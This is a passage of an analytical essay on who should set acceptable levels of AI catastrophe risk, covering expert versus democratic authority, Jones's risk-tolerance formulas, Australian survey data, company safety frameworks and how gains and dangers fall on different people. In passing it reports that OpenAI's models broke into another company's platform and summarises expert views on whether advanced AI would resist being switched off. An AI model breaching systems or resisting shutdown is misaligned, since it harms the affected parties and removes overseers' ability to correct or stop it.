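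Cairns suggests giving the public control over such categories and letting scientists apply them, much as legislators write laws and judges apply them. Scientists then wouldn't have to consult the public about every test result. For AI, this would stop a company from quietly redefining a danger threshold when its new model came close to it. But it would still leave the evaluators a good deal of power. The seven pathologists in 1990 still had to vote even though they were using a recently agreed system for classifying rat livers.

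European law leaves many such choices open. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that under the AI Act somebody has to choose how to measure a risk to a right such as privacy, how to combine different risks and what level to accept. Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. The act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic" risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Engineers can count the operations, but deciding which models deserve stricter rules also requires a value judgment.

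### Citizens choose the ends, experts find the means

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes a division of labour in which citizens choose the aims of their society and experts find the means. For example, a parliament could set a limit on AI danger and leave specialists to apply it. Experts can then use what they know, and voters don't need to understand virology. This works well when the aim is clear and the experts can tell whether they are achieving it.

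AI policy often fails to meet those conditions. A parliament might tell an agency to speed up cures and prevent outbreaks without saying what to do about a model that would speed up cures but make outbreaks more likely. The agency would then have to rank the two aims itself. The means can also have drawbacks that citizens care about. Watching everyone who uses a biology model might be effective against terrorists, but whether to live under such surveillance isn't a technical question.

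Even a clear numerical limit wouldn't keep value judgments out of the assessment, because evaluators' choices about which errors to risk affect the number they compare with the limit. Fjørtoft (2023), in *Inductive Risk and the Legitimacy of Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, concludes that an unelected body needs more democratic input the more inductive risk it handles. He measures that risk by how uncertain the experts are and how serious their errors would be. Analysts who test whether a red button on a website attracts more clicks than a blue one can choose their own standard of evidence, because their errors would do little harm. A body that approves frontier AI models would face high uncertainty and could make serious errors, so by Fjørtoft's standard it would need a lot of democratic input.

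freedomandutility (2021), a contributor to an online debate about expert rule, argues in *Technocracy vs populism* that greater uncertainty favours public opinion, but that larger differences between the outcomes of the available policies favour experts. Decisions about existential risk involve both, so the two considerations conflict. This seems a fair criticism of any simple rule. When billions of lives may be at stake, either a wrong estimate of p or a threshold that most people would find reckless would be disastrous.

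### Rule by specialized institutions

Anne Jeffrey, in *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, would give experts more than the choice of means. She defends rule by specialized institutions, each with authority over a subject such as medicine or climate science. Such an institution has knowledge that ordinary citizens couldn't work out even with plenty of time and all the data. Its authority comes from that knowledge, not from elected politicians, and the state enforces its orders, so an agency that only advises ministers doesn't qualify.

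Jeffrey's examples include emergency management. After Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, critics blamed the slow response partly on President George W. Bush's inexperienced head of FEMA, the disaster agency, and partly on local politicians who took too long to declare an emergency. Jeffrey imagines merging FEMA with the National Weather Service, so that the agency would automatically gain its powers when forecasters found an emergency. An equivalent for AI would be a testing institute whose finding that a model could help make a weapon automatically blocked its release. This would be attractive when the president is friendly with the company's owner, because the block would not depend on the president's decision.

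Jeffrey's proposal depends on wide agreement about who the experts are. She thinks each specialist community already has standards for deciding this, which is plausible in meteorology. But in AI, someone who builds models may know little about the research on losing control of them, and model builders would probably appoint different people than loss-of-control researchers would.

Jeffrey also recognises that citizens might object to taking orders from bodies they can't vote out. She answers that the institutions should issue only directives that leave people several options, so that citizens can still deliberate, choose and contest. During an epidemic, an institute might let people choose between a vaccine and regular testing. But individuals would have no such choice about an outbreak that a released model had made possible. The institute could offer the options to parliament instead, but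 parliament would then decide, and the arrangement would no longer be expert rule in Jeffrey's sense.

One of her examples also suggests that an institution's expertise is hard to separate from politics. She treats the World Trade Organization's ruling on the EU ban on seal products as a case of specialized authority, but in 2014 the WTO's appeal judges accepted that the EU could defend such a ban as a protection of public morals, which is not mainly a technical question.

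### Whose idea of catastrophe

Much of the thinking about AI's worst dangers comes from a small academic field that studies existential risk. Cremer and Kemp, who worked at research centres in that field, argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that its most influential approach builds in contested values. They call the approach techno-utopian and identify three main beliefs behind it. Transhumanists value the prospect of humans becoming something greater through technology. Total utilitarians want the greatest total well-being across everyone who will ever live. Strong longtermists think the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the very distant future.

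Value judgments affect what counts as a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk to include a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". Under that definition, a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just like one that died in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would regard the two as equivalent.

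They also affect the threshold for releasing a model. Suppose a dangerous model would kill everyone, and the cautious evaluator's figure of 99 counted only the eight billion or so people now alive. Cremer and Kemp cite an estimate that at least 10<sup>16</sup> people could still come to exist if humanity stays on Earth. Counting them equally with the living makes L more than a million times larger, so the threshold falls from 1% to roughly one in a hundred million. No test could show that a powerful model was that safe. But the same outlook can make B enormous if delay might prevent humanity from ever reaching technological maturity. A small change in moral theory could therefore justify either banning a model or hurrying to build it.

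Cremer and Kemp concede that an unpopular moral view may be correct, but they argue that relying on a single unrepresentative view is risky when nobody knows which one is right. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They want researchers to study how likely extinction is separately from how bad it would be, and to submit policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

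The charge is fair, but it applies to less of AI risk than it may seem to. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would agree on avoiding extinction, and parents can want their children to survive without having a theory about 10<sup>16</sup> future people. They also criticised the field for prioritising AI based on speculation about systems nobody had built. That criticism has weakened since 2021, now that OpenAI's models have broken into another company's platform. Their confidence that diverse groups make better decisions rests partly on theoretical models and computer simulations, which may not describe how an actual assembly would handle AI.

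### When the dispute is about facts

Value judgments matter less when people who disagree about AI risk disagree mainly about p, as they often do. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Their estimates are so far apart that the difference between the two evaluators' values would not change either man's decision. Yampolskiy would stop AI and LeCun would continue at both the first evaluator's threshold of 10% and the second's threshold of 1%.

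The 111 experts whom Field surveyed also differed in what they expected AI systems to be like. Those who saw AI as a tool that people can control tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that other people exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. Other experts thought of advanced AI as an agent that would try to preserve itself. Among experts who knew the research on supervising very capable systems fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always switch AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. These are factual disagreements about how machines will behave, so some of the experts must be wrong.

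But differences in knowledge seem to explain only a little of this split. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so knowing the concept accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Reading a short article about AI risk barely changed anyone's views. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and people with strong opinions may have been more willing to do so. Experts who wanted human-level AI soon were also much more confident about the off switch than those who never wanted it, but either attitude could have led to the other. Field didn't ask how they would weigh cures against danger, so we can't tell from his survey how much of the disagreement comes from values.

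Comparing experts with the public gives clearer evidence of factual disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports three groups' estimates of the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among AI experts, 70% among superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), and 35% among the general public. All three groups answered the same question about a defined event, so moral differences don't directly explain the gap.

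This is a problem for opponents of expert rule because, if the experts are right, a public that relied on its own estimate would release models it would have stopped had it known the danger. An error this large could easily outweigh the advantage people have in knowing their own lives, which would make premise 4 false. Nobody can check the forecasts until 2050, but the public has no obvious source of better information about AI.

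Still, some factual questions aren't technical. Superforecasters, whose reputation doesn't rest on knowledge of AI, rated the danger slightly higher than the AI experts did. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of humanity, forecasters disagreed about whether earlier, smaller disasters would prompt governments to act in time. A political scientist may know more than an engineer about how governments would respond.

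The experts' estimates also depended heavily on how fast AI improves. Their median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. This fivefold difference is smaller than the tenfold difference between the two evaluators' thresholds. Someone who would accept a 5% chance over the century would go ahead in the slow case and stop in the rapid one, and so would have good reason to listen to experts about the speed of progress. But the experts' forecasts can't establish whether 5% is the right limit. The public's lower forecast doesn't show how much risk the public would accept either, because people who think a disaster fairly unlikely may still be less willing than the experts to take the chance.

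## How much risk people are willing to accept

Suppose people all agree that advanced AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of making everyone ten times richer. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how much better life would be with ten times the money.

### The largest risk worth taking

Let U0 be the value of a person's life without advanced AI, and U1 the value of the same life with it if nothing goes wrong. Death counts as zero. If AI kills everyone with probability p, using it has an expected value of (1 − p) × U1, because only survivors get anything out of it. Doing without it has a value of U0. The two are equal when (1 − p) × U1 = U0, so the largest one-time risk worth taking is

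p* = 1 − U0 / U1

This is another form of the threshold rule for releasing a model. The loss from withholding a safe model is U1 − U0, and the loss from releasing a dangerous one is U0. p* is 50% if AI would make life twice as good, and about 9% if it would make life 10% better.

To put numbers into the formula, someone has to say how much a year of life is worth compared with the things people buy. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones starts from a common estimate of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American who might live another 40 years. That makes a year of life worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year.

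The formula also depends on the curvature of utility, which is how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. With a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and with a curvature of 3, a quarter as much. The table shows what happens when AI multiplies consumption by ten. Consumption today is 1, and the constant in each formula makes a year of life worth six times yearly consumption.

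| Curvature | Value of a year with consumption c | U0 | U1 | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 6 + ln c | 6 | 8.30 | 28% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 6 | 6.90 | 13% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6 | 6.495 | 8% |

With a 10% risk of extinction, people with the first two curvatures should go ahead and people with the third should refuse, even though they all believe the same forecast and expect the same riches. Greater riches wouldn't change the third group's decision, because with a curvature of 3 the value of a year can never exceed 6.5, and even unlimited consumption would justify a risk of just under 8% at most. Logarithmic utility has no such ceiling, so unlimited consumption would justify any risk short of certain death.

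Curvature is a fact about people, not AI. Economists estimate it from how people save, insure themselves and invest, and their estimates differ. Hardly anyone could state their own curvature as a number, but people know things that bear on it, such as whether they already have most of what they want, or what they would do with a much larger income.

### Why longer lives matter more than riches

In the simplest version of his model, Jones lets society choose how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying, so at some point they should stop. With logarithmic utility, they should stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times as rich and have run a 33% risk of extinction. With a utility curvature of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer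 and have run a 4% risk. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, they shouldn't use the AI at all under any of the three curvatures Jones considers. He calls both risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how much the answer can change.

His fuller model needs no such figure, because it calculates the largest one-time risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite. AI may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy to 200.

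| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and doubled life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The cutoffs for curvatures 2 and 3 in the first column are lower than in the tenfold example because people would get much richer even without AI. With a curvature of 2, the future has a value of 325 without AI and about 342 with it. Even infinite consumption would only raise the value to 350, so faster growth can add little. Doubling life expectancy raises it to about 458, because an extra year of life is worth nearly as much as the years before it. Jones says that longer lives and the risk of extinction are "in the same units".

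People can also disagree about whether to release AI because their forecasts about medicine differ. Two people with a curvature of 2 who both put the risk at 10% should make opposite choices if one expects AI to double life expectancy and the other expects only economic growth. Biologists may know which forecast is more likely to be right.

The model also contains moral choices. Its planner adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each date and gives later years less weight. When Jones gives the future nearly as much weight as the present, the cutoff for infinite consumption with a curvature of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. But if AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises to 91%, because longer lives then benefit an enormous number of future people, whom the planner counts in full. Few people would accept a nine in ten chance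 of extinction in exchange for longer lives, and those who wouldn't could reasonably reject the planner's way of counting.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same danger in both cases. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is much worse and would want lower cutoffs. He also points out that poorer people, who would gain more from extra money, would accept larger gambles than rich people.

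### What 933 Australians said

The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) put some of these choices to 933 Australians in 2025. Michael Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 94% of respondents expected AI systems to meet or exceed commercial aviation safety standards. Eighty percent supported delaying advanced AI by ten years if that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a fifty-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life.

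In a random sample of this size, chance would move these percentages by only about three points either way, which matters less than how people understood the questions.

Jones's formulas can be used to compare the ten-year delay with going ahead at once, assuming that the catastrophe is extinction, that ordinary growth continues during the delay, and that AI then arrives with the smaller risk. With a curvature of 2, waiting is worth about 335 and going ahead about 325, so people with that curvature should support the delay. If AI would also double life expectancy, going ahead is slightly better, at 435 against 430, because many people would die while they waited. With logarithmic utility, going ahead is better even if nobody lives longer. People may therefore support the delay because they are averse to risk or because they don't expect AI to extend anyone's life, and the 80% figure doesn't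 show how many had each reason.

Supporting the delay also doesn't mean accepting the 0.5% risk that would remain. Someone who thinks both risks are outrageous would still choose the smaller one.

The refusal of a 1% risk is harder to explain by curvature. In Jones's model, raising life expectancy from 100 to 120 would by itself justify a risk of between 8% and 10%, whether curvature is 1, 2 or 3. Half of the Australians turned down the same gain plus a solution to climate change, at a much smaller risk. Some may think, as Jones says many people do, that the end of humanity would be worse than the same number of separate deaths. Others may object to anyone risking the lives of people who haven't agreed to it. The formula leaves out both values, and neither is a mistake.

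But some people may have rejected the premises of the question. Only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, so many may have doubted that the risk would really be 1% or that the 20 years would arrive. Evidence could change those beliefs about companies and machines, so a decision-maker would be wrong to read these people's refusal as a settled unwillingness to run a 1% risk.

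One way to find out is to ask people for their reasons, as *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) does on a smaller subject. It presents people with a scenario in which generative AI helps resolve legal conflicts, has them rate how acceptable the risk is, and asks them to explain the trade-off behind their rating. On five-point scales, they rated the danger as middling in severity (3.02) but likely to affect many people (3.62). A similar follow-up question about the 1% risk could separate people who disbelieved the offer from those who believed it and still refused.

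Other polling suggests that the caution in SARA isn't specific to that survey. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reports that 65% of respondents to a survey by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, said AI's potential risks to society outweigh its potential benefits, up from 52% in 2024. But Australians may be unusually cautious. The same article cites a Pew survey of more than 30 countries in which they were among the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI.

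### Testing the 4,000-fold gap

Noetel argues that AI is at least 4,000 times more dangerous than the aviation standard most Australians want. He puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at one in 30 million, and quotes forecasters who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. These figures can't be compared directly, because one covers a single journey and the other about 75 years. Dividing 2% by one in 30 million gives 600,000, not the 4,000 he uses.

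His figure seems to come from comparing deaths per year. He likens the danger of AI to five crashes a day of the Dreamliner, a large passenger jet. With about 330 people on each plane, that is roughly 600,000 deaths a year, or 4,000 times the 150 or so on commercial flights. This comparison is fairer because both figures are annual.

The gap of 4,000 still depends heavily on how many people the catastrophe would kill. A 2% risk spread over 75 years produces 600,000 expected deaths a year only if the catastrophe kills a little over two billion people. The gap would be about 1,500 if it killed a tenth of humanity and about 15,000 if it killed everyone. All three gaps are very large, so Noetel's general point holds, but the 4,000 is much less exact than it looks.

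Comparing the two dangers by expected deaths also leaves out whether people can learn from an accident. Aviation became as safe as it is partly because investigators could study a crash and change the rules before the next one. An AI system with a small risk of killing everyone would kill nobody in most years, but if the accident happened, there might be no one left to learn from it.

The 94% of Australians probably did not have any such number in mind either. "Safety standards" can mean licensed pilots, regular inspections and a duty to report faults, all of which people could want for AI without knowing how many passengers die each year. If they did mean the death rate, their demand was very strict. A system whose only danger was killing all 8.2 billion people would match aviation's 150 deaths a year only if its annual risk were below one in 50 million. Yet half of the same sample did not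 refuse a risk of 1%. If those people would accept that risk, at least 44% of the sample both wanted aviation-level safety and would accept a risk far greater than that of flying. They may not be confused, because only the question about the 1% risk mentions something they would have to give up.

### How experts and the public weigh risk and benefit

If experts weigh risk differently from other people, their decisions could be wrong for everyone else even when their forecasts are right. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. A peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in *AI & Society* in April 2026.

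Each participant saw 15 scenarios drawn at random from a list of 71, which ranged from AI developing a sense of humour to AI destroying humanity. They rated how likely each was within ten years, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100 and estimated how strongly the risk and usefulness ratings predicted the overall ratings.

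| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +25 | +13 |
| Risk | +19 | +35 |
| Benefit | +15 | −5 |
| Overall verdict | −4 | −20 |
| Change in verdict for 10 more points of risk | −2.0 | −3.6 |
| Change in verdict for 10 more points of benefit | +6.2 | +7.0 |

Risk counted for about half as much as benefit among the public and about a third as much among the experts. The difference in the weight of risk, about 0.17 on a one-to-one scale, is probably not due to chance, because the standard errors are 0.06 for the experts and 0.02 for the public.

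The public disliked AI more than the experts did, and nearly all of the gap comes from how risky and how useful each group thought the scenarios would be, not from the greater weight the public gave to risk. Applying the experts' equation to the public's average ratings still gives a verdict of about −20. Applying the public's equation to the experts' ratings gives about 0, a little better than the experts' own verdict. The experts gave risk less weight, but this was offset by their slightly negative verdicts on scenarios they rated as neutral on both risk and benefit.

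The question about risk asked what each development would mean "for you personally", so the public's ratings may not differ from experts' only because the public lacks information. If a professor of machine learning correctly expects AI to help her career and a translator correctly expects it to end his, their different ratings aren't a disagreement. Brauner and colleagues also asked about risk to society, but left it out of the analysis because the answers were so similar to those about personal risk. People may judge society's prospects by their own, or they may not have distinguished the two questions.

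The public's ratings may also express a general feeling about AI, since someone who distrusts it may mark it down on every scale without weighing its risks against its benefits. Members of the public who rated AI as riskier tended to rate it as less useful, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among experts. The survey didn't measure how large a chance of disaster people would accept for a given benefit, so the weights in the table aren't risk tolerances and can't go into the formula for p*.

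### What the companies have written down

AI companies have to decide how much risk to accept, whether or not anyone asks the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The assessment was done for SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

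By their standard, a framework should state the greatest risk the company will accept, as a probability and a severity. For instance, a company could say that it will accept no more than a one in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. Many relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

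Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated risk tolerance still has one, because it accepts whatever risk remains after the safeguards it chooses. But outsiders can't easily tell how large that risk is, or whether the company has started accepting more without saying so. Some companies weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks, without a clear justification. Several also measure their risk against their competitors', which would allow all of them to become more dangerous together.

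California can fine a large AI company up to $1 million for violating the company's own framework, but the state can hardly enforce a risk limit that the company has never stated.

The scores cover only what companies had published by 2025, so a company may have worked out a tolerance in private. A company could also defend its vagueness by saying that nobody can yet estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to compare it with one in 100,000. This defence has some merit, because a precise limit that no one can check might reassure people without protecting them. But the companies' own staff still decide when the evidence of danger is strong enough to stop, and they could publish worked examples of results that would and wouldn't make them stop.

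Nobody can currently tell whether a company's risk tolerance is closer to Jones's 1.9%, his 35%, or the wishes of the Australians who refused 1%.

### Whether any of these answers should bind a decision-maker

Laypeople judge risk differently from experts. In work that the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began in the 1970s, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts ranked it twentieth, and their rankings largely followed the number of deaths each activity caused in a year. The League members estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest deaths of the 30 in an average year, but they rated it as very risky because they thought a bad year could be catastrophic and because the danger seemed involuntary and hard to control.

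People can dread a catastrophe more than the same number of scattered deaths without misreading the statistics, though they may still overestimate how likely the catastrophe is.

A person who says that a 1% risk is too much is mostly stating a preference, not reporting a harm she has experienced. That preference can conflict with her interests, as when a nervous person turns down a gamble that would have given her 20 good years. This weakens premise 2, which is about what people know of their interests.

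An expert's preference about risk isn't knowledge. An engineer who would accept a 20% risk of extinction for a tenfold rise in consumption, and a bus driver who would refuse, may differ only in how quickly extra consumption loses value to them. The engineer can correct the driver's forecast but has no better claim to decide how much extra money improves a life. Even the $10 million value of a life in Jones's calculation is based on ordinary people's choices, since economists usually derive such values from the extra pay workers get for slightly more dangerous jobs.

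The workers' choices are also a reason not to treat any single figure as binding. They concern small risks, often around one in 10,000 a year, which fall on the person who takes the job and gets the pay. They are therefore weak evidence about whether people would accept a 5% risk of killing everyone, including those who would have refused.

An agency that tried to follow SARA literally would soon run into problems. If the demand for aviation-level safety were read as a death rate, it would stop almost any advanced AI. The question about the 1% risk produced no majority for the agency to follow. The delay had the clearest support, but healthy people might have outvoted patients, as they could in a referendum on the drug model.

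The direction of the answers deserves more weight than the exact numbers. Most respondents preferred a long wait to a 5% risk, 72% wanted the government to prioritize managing risks over promoting innovation, and the Lowy survey found similar caution a year later. A minister who went ahead at a 5% risk without explaining why these people were wrong would replace their attitude to risk with her own, or with a company's.

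The minister could also find out how firm the answers are. Researchers could offer half of a new sample a cut in the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and the other half a rise in the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 95% to 99.5%, which is the same offer. They could also tell some people in each half which medicines would arrive ten years late. If support for the delay stayed near 80% in every group, she would have a strong reason to wait. If it fell to 40% among those told about the medicines, she would have learned little from the original answer about what Australians were willing to give up.

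## Who gains, who bears the risk, and who cannot speak

The SARA survey presented everyone with the same trade-off between risk and benefit. But a real AI system could put everyone in the same danger while making some people rich and others poorer, so a risk worth taking for one person may not be worth taking for another.

### Three people in the same danger

Suppose an owner of AI shares, an electrician and a translator all consume the same amount today. If advanced AI works, the owner's consumption rises tenfold, the electrician's rises by 20% and the translator's falls by 20%. If it goes wrong, all three die. The table applies the formula for p*, the largest one-time risk worth taking, with a curvature of 2 and Jones's figure for the value of a year of life.

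| | Consumption with AI | Value of a year with AI | p* | Expected change at a 4% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 10 (now 1) | 6.90 (now 6) | 13% | +0.62 |
| Electrician | 1.2 (now 1) | 6.17 (now 6) | 2.7% | −0.08 |
| Translator | 0.8 (now 1) | 5.75 (now 6) | none | −0.48 |
| All three | 12 (now 3) | 18.82 (now 18) | 4.3% | +0.06 |

The owner should accept a risk of up to about 13% and the electrician about 3%. The translator should accept none, because she would be worse off even if nothing went wrong. At a 4% risk the total is slightly higher with AI than without it, although two of the three people lose.

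Anyone who cares only about the total would go ahead. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* explains that maximizing expected utility is strictly impersonal, so a large enough advantage to one person can always justify a disadvantage to another. This approach also makes no moral distinction between risking one's own life for a gain and risking somebody else's. Most people think that distinction matters a great deal. Even if the owner may gamble her own life for a fortune, it doesn't follow that she may gamble the translator's.

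The figures also assume that the three people start out equally well off. If the owner already consumed ten times as much as the average American, another tenfold rise would justify a risk of only 1.3%. An electrician living on half the average would accept about 6% for a 20% gain. For much poorer people, the formula gives absurd results. With a curvature of 2, it gives life a negative value below about $5,700 of consumption a year, which implies that a large share of humanity would be better off dead, so it can't be used to decide what risks the world's poorest people should accept.

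### The total, the worst off and consent

Some philosophers would give priority to the worst off, counting a gain or loss for more when it goes to someone who has less. In the strictest version, only the worst-off person's position counts. The translator would be worst off if AI succeeded, so this version forbids it even if there were no risk. A much milder version also forbids it at a 4% risk, because counting her loss 15% more heavily than the owner's gain is enough to make the total unfavorable.

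Others start from what each person could accept. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* describes contractualism as the view that morality is about what we can justify to the people our actions affect. People can justify road traffic to one another because nearly everyone benefits from it and helps create the danger. The translator can fairly complain that she gets only the danger. But the owner can complain about a ban. In the table's units, the owner would lose 0.62 from a ban, and the translator would lose 0.48 from going ahead. The translator's complaint is stronger only if making someone worse off is more serious than failing to make someone rich, and the formula for p* doesn't settle that.

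Compensation could satisfy all three people. At a 4% risk, the electrician and the translator would each break even if their consumption rose to 1.33. This would cost the owner 0.67, less than 7% of her new consumption, and if she paid slightly more, everyone would be better off. If the three shared the whole gain equally, each would accept a risk of up to 11%. The AI system would be just as dangerous as before, so the risk people should accept depends on taxes as well as on safety tests.

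The translator can't easily arrange this for herself. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) describes a household whose consumption falls by a quarter when AI makes the economy 50% larger. The household can buy shares in listed AI companies but not the founders' private stakes, so it can't fully insure itself and may prefer to block AI that would probably benefit it. Chen acknowledges that this result holds only if there is no risk of extinction. AI agents wrote most of the paper to Chen's specification.

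Governments could compensate such households instead. Transfers usually waste some money, but the paper argues that explosive growth would leave plenty to share. Even if half of every payment were wasted, the owner in the example would keep about 8.7 of her 10. But she would have to pay after AI had made her rich, when she might be powerful enough to refuse. Compensation would also be impossible if AI killed everyone.

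### Who can afford to wait

People with equal incomes can still disagree about AI if some of them are likely to die much sooner. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, and notes that 170,000 people die every day. In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would raise that to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the risk that AI kills everyone, their life expectancy goes up when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

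Bostrom then asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Let m0 be the yearly death rate now, m1 the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. Under his assumptions, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The best launch date then depends on how long a person would otherwise live:

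| Years left without AI | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | After 12.7 years | 13% |
| 40 | After 9.4 years | 19% |
| 10 | After 4 months | 48% |
| 2 | At once | 50% |

A woman with ten years left to live and her granddaughter with sixty could both understand their interests perfectly and still want dates more than twelve years apart.

Bostrom thinks people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and many can't wait. Giving priority to the worst off would therefore favour speed. The same principle counted against AI in the translator example, because AI made her the worst off. So it matters a lot whether people who are badly off now would get the benefits. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, predicts that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries, since a few rich countries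 have most of the advanced chips and leading companies.

Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would lengthen everyone's life, and sets aside most other questions about who benefits. But in his simplest calculation, even a one in a hundred chance of getting the treatment would justify a 25% risk of death for someone with 40 years left. I think this mostly shows how heavily the result depends on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. Bostrom says that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left. When he values extra years less the longer a life already is, the best launch dates move later, but usually not by much.

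Bostrom also considers but rejects the view that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years, which would mean that the young have the most to lose and the launch should come significantly later. One reason is a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who would have decided for them underestimated how much they wanted to keep that time. This supports premise 2, because even people close enough to a patient to take on that role misjudged the patient's wishes.

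Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's calculation ignores what most people want. He expects that an average person would find it crazy to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but half of the Australians in the SARA survey refused even a 1% risk. He also complains that Bostrom leaves out future generations and never mentions consent.

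Bostrom says that he counts only people now alive, and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that he leaves out future generations, whom he defers to later work. It doesn't answer the complaint about consent, because even a correct estimate of everyone's life expectancy doesn't give anyone permission to risk their lives.

Adding up years of life also hides who gets them. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can stand for the expected share of people who die. Killing 97 out of every 100 people so that the other three could live for 1,400 years each would then count as a slight improvement, though hardly anyone would allow it. The three would have 4,200 years between them, compared with the 4,000 that all hundred would have had. A defender could say that a gamble everyone shares is fairer than a massacre. That seems right,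 but it relies on a principle about how to distribute danger, not on the total years of life.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recognizes that AI companies can't just copy the rule that a doctor needs a patient's informed consent. If everyone on Earth had a veto, no project that affected many people could go ahead, and under any weaker rule, some people couldn't opt out. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know a good deal about it. The electrician and the translator could then outvote the owner. But the owner could also win the electrician's vote with a payment, and together they could expose the translator to the danger without her consent.

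### From one's own interests to fair shares

The translator knows better than any engineer what losing a fifth of her income would do to her, but she can't work out from that alone how much the owner owes her. Similarly, when people have to share something scarce, knowing their own interests isn't enough to settle how to divide it. They need some further reason for choosing one division over another.

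*Why They Disagree* (2025) finds both kinds of question in a dispute about AI's gains. Of its four root disagreements, two are about causes, such as whether an unequal distribution will correct itself, and two are about what is owed to people harmed by a change that is good on average. Better economic data could help resolve the disagreements about causes. The translator's account of her life would help show how badly the change harms her, but people could accept all of it and still disagree about what she is owed.

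Premise 2 relies on people's knowledge of their own position, which the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both saw as a source of bias in questions of fairness. Each imagined people choosing without that knowledge. Harsanyi asked what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected. In the example, they would have one chance in three of being each person and should accept a risk of up to 4.3%, the same limit as for someone who maximized the total. Rawls thought people would protect whoever ended up worst off, so his reasoning would reject AI in the example unless the translator received compensation.

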